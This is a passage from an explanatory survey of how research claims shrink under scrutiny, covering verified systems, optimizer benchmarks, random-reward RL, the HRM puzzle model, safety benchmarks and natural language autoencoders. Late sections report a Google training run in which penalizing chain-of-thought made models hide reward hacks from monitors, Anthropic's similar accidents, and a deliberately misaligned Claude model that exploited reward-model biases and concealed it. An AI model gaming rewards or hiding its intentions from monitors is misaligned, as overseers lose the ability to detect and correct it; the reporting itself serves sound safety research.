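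More than eight months of searching uncovered no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. But the proofs depended on unproved assumptions about the protocols' surroundings. For instance, the programmers of one system assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once. When a message arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and overwrote newer data. Nine of the 11 bugs in the code connecting the protocols to their surroundings could crash a server or make it hang.

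One specification bug shows how a proof can cover less than users expect. The server in the IronFleet system ignored duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn this protection off, and the program still passed verification. A bank using such a program could process the same withdrawal twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

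The bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code. The three systems have 20,000 to 54,000 lines each, while the parts where the bugs occurred typically have a few hundred. The tests Fonseca and colleagues wrote for those parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

They also compared the protocols with those in mature unverified systems, where users had reported many bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion, objected to this baseline because proofs take a lot of work. The fair question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study doesn't show this, since nobody rebuilt the same systems and spent the equivalent effort on testing.

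### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics avoids many of these problems because a theorem about numbers doesn't depend on a disk or a network. A proof checker uses fixed rules to check each step of a formal proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is settled, whether a person or an AI found the proof. Readers only need to check that the formal statement matches the headline.

Suppose a headline announces a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The formal statement should be "for every number n, there is a prime larger than n". If it is instead "for every prime n, there is a number larger than n", a proof checker will accept a proof, but the result is trivial. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions cannot be met, like the test in Fonseca and colleagues' study that could never fail. Definitions can also differ from everyday usage. In Lean, a widely used proof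 checker, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

Comparing a theorem's formal and informal statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Chakrabarti and colleagues had to rewrite GPT-6.1 Sol's proof of the fourth-power gap before they could verify it by reading. If the proof had been formalized, a proof checker could have confirmed it without anyone making it readable first.

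A proof checker can only rule out errors in the proof. In 2016, it could have confirmed the running time of Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm, but not that classical algorithms would stay slower.

Some neural network verifiers already produce proofs that a separate program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs when a verifier claims that no counterexample exists, but Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a long-term goal. It would have caught a false proof like Marabou's without anyone having to find a counterexample.

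### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees from single networks to AI systems acting in the world. In this proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

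The 2026 competition included small problems with all three parts. In one benchmark, a neural network steers a simulated drone with four rotors. The specification concerns a quantity similar to energy that should fall as the drone settles into a stable position. Two verifiers resolved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. However, the world model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, and the proofs don't cover how far a real drone departs from that approximation.

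This illustrates the main objection to the proposal, which is that most of the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification. Six numbers describe the drone's state. A guarantee that a general-purpose assistant won't cause serious harm would require a model of how people respond to its advice and a precise definition of serious harm. The programmers in Fonseca and colleagues' study made mistakes about disks and network messages, which are far easier to describe than people.

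*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection, arguing that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. If designers are unsure about something, the model can include more possibilities than could really happen. For example, a drone's model could include every wind up to a certain speed without predicting the weather. Designers can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over them.

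This reply works best for systems with a narrow task. Allowing for more possibilities can make a true specification harder to prove. In the cat and dog example, the specification was true for both ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, but the simple proof worked only for ε = 0.25. The model also still has to cover every effect that matters for the specification. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a violation to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the proved bound.

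By 2026, all three parts had come together for small control problems. Besides the drone, the competition included a set of nine common control tasks whose states can be described with two to six numbers. In each task, the safety property must hold for every state in a bounded region. The strongest verifiers settled every problem in this set too, so verification itself is no longer the obstacle for systems this small.

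### Estimating instead of proving

An accurate estimate of how often a network will do something harmful is a weaker goal than proof. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the harmful outputs. This is impractical for rare events, since a one-in-a-billion event takes about a billion runs to see once. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to calculate such probabilities from the network's weights instead.

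The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an idealized example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows how the catastrophe depends on the three events can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

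In 2025 the center set itself the test of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does, in about the same computing time. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so for ε = 0.01 the center's method must match 10,000 runs. The method must also be mechanistic, which roughly means that it can't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and nothing in its structure gives reason to expect an average other than 0 on the rest. The estimate must then be 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1.

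The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, up to roughly the size of the network. In the first version of the test, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The center fixed this by requiring good estimates for many related questions chosen at random. The center still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people can disagree about which methods qualify.

This standard is unusually clear compared with the scores for sparse autoencoders. The baseline is simple and strong, both methods get the same computing budget, and anyone can check the result by sampling for much longer.

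By the end of 2025, the center had methods for several artificial problems, including networks with random weights, but had not yet published the details. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then gave the details for those networks. The method resembles interval bound propagation, but passes averages and correlations through the layers instead of lowest and highest values.

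For the hidden unit in the earlier example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The average of max(0, x₁ + x₂) is then exactly 1/√π, or about 0.564. A formula gives this directly, while sampling takes about 21,000 runs to reach a typical error of 1%. In deeper layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks how they deviate from it. Tracking more kinds of deviation makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

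| Hidden layers, each with 256 units | Result at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | error equal to that of sampling with about 1,000 times the computation |
| 4 | error equal to that of sampling with 10 to 100 times the computation |
| 8 | worse than sampling when the method tracks the most detail |

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method's speedup grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used ReLU. An ablation supported the theory. When they removed two corrections it had suggested, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. A stronger baseline, which spreads the samples more evenly than chance would, was at most about ten times better than ordinary sampling.

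The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and leaves out redundant operations that the current program still performs. Minor steps also take up most of the program's running time. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect better programming to fix this, but for now the practical advantage is smaller than the one in the table.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. Random sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, and its estimates would be less accurate on average than guessing zero.

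All of these guarantees are for untrained networks. The method works reliably only on random networks, which the tests of sparse autoencoders used as a control on which a method should fail. Training adds structure that the averages may miss. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the estimates become less reliable as the weights move away from random values.

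The Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd have started a public contest to improve on the center's algorithms for random networks. As with BlueQubit's peaked circuits, an open challenge may quickly show how good the published method is.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, says that to handle trained models the center still needs a way to detect structure as training creates it, a way to handle real data instead of bell curves, and a precise definition of the behavior to aim for. The last of these is the specification problem again, and the researcher calls it the most neglected part of the plan. On detecting structure, the center doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

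## Training-method claims after equal tuning and independent evaluation, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can rarely prove that one way of training a neural network is better than another, so they train models with both methods and compare the scores. Those scores also depend on the hyperparameters, random choices during training and details of the test. By 2018 two studies had shown how much this can matter. In one, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used a large automatic search to tune several language model designs. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs whose inventors had reported record scores.

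Peter Henderson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

### Claims of faster pretraining

Most of the cost of a large language model comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. It divides the recent average of the weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, and shrinks the weight a little at every step (weight decay). The learning rate sets the overall size of the steps.

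Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the patterns in the gradient but makes their singular values roughly equal. For a gradient like the earlier table of users and films, with singular values of 12 and 8, Muon would give both patterns roughly the same strength.

Inventors of new optimizers claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for Soap, 2 times for Sophia, MARS and Muon, and 3 times for Dion. A speedup of 2 times means AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) later tested AdamW and ten alternatives and found no speedup above 1.4 times.

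### How a poor baseline doubles a speedup

Suppose AdamW with a good learning rate has a loss of 3 + 1/√D after D billion tokens, and with a poor learning rate needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss. A new, carefully tuned optimizer has a true speedup of 1.1.

| Method | Tokens to reach a loss of 3.5 | Loss after 4 billion tokens | Speedup of the new optimizer over it |
|---|---|---|---|
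| AdamW, poor learning rate | 8 billion | 3.71 | 2.2 |
| AdamW, good learning rate | 4 billion | 3.50 | 1.1 |
| New optimizer | 3.6 billion | 3.48 | |

The inventors would honestly measure a speedup of 2.2, and half of it would be due to AdamW's learning rate.

Several published comparisons used AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. In one of their searches, they also found that doubling the warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) and halving the batch size reduced AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, a larger difference than the one between the two well-tuned optimizers in the table.

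Wen and colleagues gave every optimizer the same kind of search, because using the same settings for all of them would have been unfair. The best weight decay, for example, is about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. They varied one setting at a time over a list of values, kept a new value if it reduced the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They ran this search for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. For larger runs, they searched only the settings whose best values had changed between those combinations.

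The speedup was highest, at 1.4 times, for the smallest models, which had 130 million weights. It fell to about 1.3 for models with 300 to 520 million weights and about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW, was about as fast as Muon at the largest size. On ten benchmarks, the largest models averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, so the small gain in loss did not raise the average benchmark score.

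Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimizers in the middle of a run. The learning rate usually falls at the end of training, and the optimizers' ranking can change several times as it does.

### Larger models and running time

The decline in Muon's advantage with size might mean that Muon is not much use for large models, or that its settings were slightly wrong there. A full search at 1.2 billion weights takes a lot of compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, the comparison was unfair to the new method this time.

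Later work suggests that incorrect settings were part of the problem. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that Muon and similar optimizers keep their advantage if researchers adjust the settings correctly as models grow. For example, it finds that the best weight decay is inversely proportional to the network's width.

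*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) changed the optimizer instead. In many modern networks, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant hardly affects the output, so mainly the matrix's direction matters. But the matrix's length affects how fast that direction changes. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns a matrix of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, and a matrix of length 20 by half as much. Weight decay controls the rate of turning indirectly by keeping the weights small. The new method, Hyperball, fixes the lengths of the matrix and of each step, so the learning rate directly sets how far the matrix turns.

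With Hyperball, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion weights rose from about 10% to between 20 and 30%, and a model with 8 billion weights ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion runs by hand, the practice that the first paper had criticized. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball reduced AdamW's count from 5,625 to 4,875, but a tuned version of Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without it, and the loss differed by less than 0.001. The evidence that a better optimizer can keep its lead in larger models is therefore good up to 1.2 billion weights but limited beyond that.

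Which optimizer performs better also depends on whether they are compared by data or by running time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers. For the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. For the same running time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon program spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer itself. Wen and colleagues had measured training in tokens, citing evidence that better programming can reduce the extra time to under 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to a lack of tuning. With one randomly chosen group of settings, its results were on average 13.66% worse than the best available, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

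Even careful comparisons can produce opposite results. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov and colleagues, found that MARS did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text processed before each weight update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and MARS is designed to reduce that noise.

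### Starting scores in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a math problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such methods. Most had reported scores for the original models well below those in the models' official releases or in standardized tests, so readers could not tell how much the training had helped. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the original model's score under a proper test.

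A model can lose points on a mathematics test for reasons unrelated to mathematics. It may reach its output limit before it finishes, or write its answer in a format that the grading program can't read. Suppose a model solves 65% of the problems but scores only 50% because the program can't read some of its correct answers. If training raises the score to 68% by teaching the model the expected format and a little mathematics, the reported gain is 18 points. The gain over a properly tested baseline is only 3 points, and a better prompt could have provided the other 15 without training.

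Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and had to guess at some of the reasons they differed. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested without them. They acknowledge that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. The cleanest test would be to run each model before and after training with the same well-chosen prompt, answer checker and limits.

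*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, found that scores on math benchmarks depend strongly on the random seed, prompt wording, text-generation settings and even hardware. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models under the same conditions, most gains from reinforcement learning were modest and far below the original claims.

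### Training with a coin toss

In an ablation of the reward, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that contained little or no information about which answers were right. Chandak and colleagues list the gains that Shao's team reported on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
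|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.6 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 |

Random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. They serve as a control, as random weights do in tests of saliency maps. On this model and benchmark, rewarding correct answers instead of rewarding at random added only about seven points. A 20-point gain from a new kind of reward on the same model and benchmark is therefore very little evidence about the reward itself.

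*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the way GRPO, the training algorithm, limits updates. An update can typically move a token's probability only to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68 and the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can never reach. Random rewards push a token up about as often as down, but for likely tokens only the downward pushes run into a limit. The model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for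 it, and the share of its answers in that style rose from 65% to over 90%.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO favored whichever action had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, showed no such bias.

### Did the model already know the answers?

Another explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with only 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards make a model that has seen the test problems switch from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

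*Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems to exclude memorized answers. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed a score based on the best of 16 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. With random or wrong rewards, it stayed near its starting score or improved slightly and unreliably, and with reversed rewards its performance collapsed. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can teach Qwen something, but weaker evidence about the gains on MATH-500, because a habit of reasoning in code may help with word problems but not with long calculations.

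Other researchers doubt that contamination explains all of the gains. According to *Checking the Checkers*, some have seen gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and calculate that the effect of GRPO's limits is too small to teach a model anything. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards the limits mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

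An experiment on OLMo-2 shows that the starting model and the prompt affect the outcome of training even when the training problems contain no mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training the model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when they received exactly the same outputs and rewards.

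Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several surprising claims about training methods, including that training on one example can work as well as training on a whole dataset. They found that many of the claims hold only when the model can already solve the task some of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with accurate rewards also worked on harder tasks.

Even a clean benchmark can be poor for comparing methods. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on the training problems of several benchmarks, then trained others on the test problems. The scores were nearly the same. Training on the test problems normally gives a large and unfair advantage. If it gives almost none, the method has nearly reached the highest score this kind of training can produce, so the benchmark can't show whether another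 method is better.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module handles planning and a fast one handles the details.

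ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested the model on 100 hidden puzzles. It scored 32%, nine points lower than on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls the 32% score impressive for such a small model. The drop is larger than usual, but the hidden puzzles may be harder than the public ones, and with samples of this size the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. ARC Prize would have expected a score of around 10% or less if the model had merely memorized the public puzzles.

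ARC Prize found much less support for the explanation of the score than for the score itself. It replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may account for part of the difference.

An outer loop that Sapient's paper had described only briefly mattered more. The model produces an answer, feeds it back in, and either revises it again or stops. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

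ARC Prize also removed 560 of the 960 training puzzles, leaving only the example pairs of the 400 puzzles in the test. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from learning the particular puzzles in the test rather than a general skill, although the training data never included the answers to the test grids. When HRM answers, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't seen in training.

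A successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, confirmed that the two modules were unnecessary. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with a single network of about 7 million weights, and its paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) then examined that model in the same way. Taking a vote over the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points over a single answer. Replacing the code that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero.

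### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety-training method can also get credit for improvements that come from the model becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They applied principal component analysis to many models' scores on ordinary capability tests and used each model's score on the first component, which captures the most variation, as its capability score. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

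Many of the correlations between capability and safety scores were high, including the one for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Correlations were generally weaker for tests of social bias. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were less safe.

The choice of metric can create such a correlation. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 99%. The first is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common metric, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The first model gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.10, so the overconfident model scores better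 because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlates closely with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone does not.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the reason. But because the correlation is across different models, it can't show why a particular training method raised one model's score. To find out, researchers also have to measure capability before and after training, and compare the trained model's safety score with that of an equally capable model that didn't receive the training.

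Developers also need to know which stage of training produced a model's safe behavior. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and gave it supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Most of the properties relevant to safety seemed to come from these two stages. The team was surprised that reinforcement learning, a more complicated method, contributed little. They don't extend this finding to other companies' models, and they say it may change in later versions of Gemini. But the result makes fine-tuning on good examples a natural baseline for any new safety method based on reinforcement learning.

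### A penalty that hid the problem

In October 2026 Google published an example of a safety measure that looked successful on one metric and failed on another. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch such shortcuts. In a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

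Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, the results for a fixed number of tasks would be roughly as follows.

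| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement during the run, even though the model was cheating more.

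Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout training, so the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline. This is only one comparison, and the run with the penalty was small and wasn't part of any production model.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake several times. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that after such accidents a model's reasoning may hide its intentions, so deliberate harmful behavior can look unintentional to developers. Later models could also learn to hide their intentions if developers start their training with the affected model's reasoning. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading its models' reasoning,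 so the accidents weakened the company's safety case less than they would have weakened one based mainly on that method.

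## A checklist for judging a new safety method, applied to a recent claim

The table lists nine claims from quantum computing, AI and software verification that shrank under scrutiny. Something useful remained in each case.

| Claim | Flaw or hidden condition | Who checked | Time until the check | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially faster recommendations (2016) | Classical methods didn't get the same data structure | Tang | 2 years | A polynomial speedup |
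| Exponentially faster radar calculations (2013) | More accuracy requires more equations | Montanaro and Pallister | 2 years | A polynomial speedup for similar problems in ordinary space |
| Peaked circuits that would take classical computers 3.2 million years (2025) | The estimate extrapolated from general-purpose simulators | IBM and others | Under 4 months | A correct quantum result without the lead in speed |
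| Guided backpropagation shows what an image classifier responds to (2014) | Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random | Adebayo and colleagues | 4 years | Maps that pick out the right object in some tests |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows (2022) | Its loss is just as low for any other yes-or-no property | Farquhar and colleagues | 1 year | Good scores when truth is the most prominent difference |
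| Sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts (2023) | Simpler methods did better on known concepts | Kantamneni, Smith, Wu and their colleagues | Under 2 years | A tool for exploring data and models |
| Three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs (2015–2016) | The proofs assumed things about networks and disks | Fonseca and colleagues | 1 to 2 years | Protocols in which nobody found a bug |
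| New optimizers that halve the cost of pretraining (2023–2024) | AdamW had poor settings | Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1 to 2 years | Speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times |
| A brain-inspired design solves puzzles (2025) | An outer loop did most of the work | ARC Prize | 2 months | A good score for a very small model |

The two fastest checks were of claims whose circuits or code anyone could download.

### Nine questions

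The same few problems recur in these cases, so a reader can check a new paper for them before anyone has tried to refute it.

1. What exactly do the authors claim? Nobody can test a headline until it names a task, a baseline and a measure. The numbers in the abstract should also appear in the results under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues' abstract says that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders, but the two scores it gives come from different baselines.
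2. Does the method solve the task in its name? It may solve a narrower one. The training objective, or the formal statement of a theorem, shows which. HHL "solves" linear equations without giving anyone a written solution.
3. Who prepares the input, and does the baseline get the same? Preparation can include much of the work, so the paper should list everything each method receives, including labels, stored data and the output of other models. Tang's algorithm needed the tree that Kerenidis and Prakash had built for a quantum computer.
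4. Is the baseline the strongest available, and did the authors tune it equally? People usually spend more time on their own method. Look for an equally large search for both methods, and for a simple competitor such as a written instruction. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made it up to twice as fast.
5. Does a random or trivial method score as well? If it does, the score says little about what the new method contributes. Authors can test this with random weights, labels or rewards. On one benchmark, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones.
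6. At what sizes did the authors test it? Results at several sizes show whether an advantage is growing or shrinking. The lead of the best new optimizers fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times as the models became about nine times larger.
7. Does the measure track what people want? The best evidence is a test in which the score and the goal could come apart. During Google's accidental training run, words about cheating became rarer in the model's reasoning while signs of cheating became more common in its solutions.
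8. Which component does the work? An ablation can answer this, as when ARC Prize replaced the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with an ordinary transformer and lost only about five points.
9. Who else has reproduced the result, and from what materials? Rerunning the authors' code catches fewer errors than rebuilding the method from its description. Reproduction also doesn't settle the other questions. The researchers who simulated the Chicago quantum experiment confirmed its reported fidelity and removed its advantage in the same paper.

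Earlier checklists had different purposes. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* offers a quick filter for people who receive far more supposed proofs than they can read. One sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics, though Aaronson names two exceptions, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, both founders of quantum computing. Aaronson adds that a paper can pass all ten tests and still be wrong, so someone eventually has to read it. Signs based on formatting have become less useful now that a language model can typeset anything.

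*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists reporting standards for scientists who use machine learning. Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on the list, which they intended for authors, referees and journals. Good reporting makes the nine questions much easier to answer. But a fully reported baseline can still be weak, so someone also has to look for a better one.

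### A method for reading activations as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns a language model's activations into text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from the explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate.

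The training score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the explanations reduce it to 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The verbalizer writes nonsense if training starts from an unmodified copy of the model. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text snippets and describe what a model might be thinking at the end of each one. Training both copies on these descriptions raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

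Anthropic's public announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The most testable claim behind it concerns a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. This model had read invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and had then learned to exploit most of those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because one document said reward models score such recipes higher. An AI agent had to find the underlying cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

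That claim is clear and has a clear baseline, but it is much narrower than the subtitle. Even with NLAs, the agent failed at least 85% of the time.

### Whether the explanations are true

Training rewards explanations for accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Some statements in the explanations are about the text the model was reading, so people can check them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about the text's theme were correct, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements that recur across several tokens are more often true, and they advise readers to look for themes. Statements about the model's thoughts can't be checked against the text, so nobody knows how often those are true.

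*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether a good reconstruction depends on true explanations. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one NLA, they asked Claude for initial descriptions in which every statement was false.

| Initial descriptions | Final reconstruction score | True statements at the start of reinforcement learning | True statements at the end |
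|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed the activations almost as well, so a high score is very poor evidence that an explanation is true. It may have scored well partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it made up everything else. In an ablation that supports this, an NLA whose initial descriptions contained only the final paragraph, which describes the last token, still scored 0.67.

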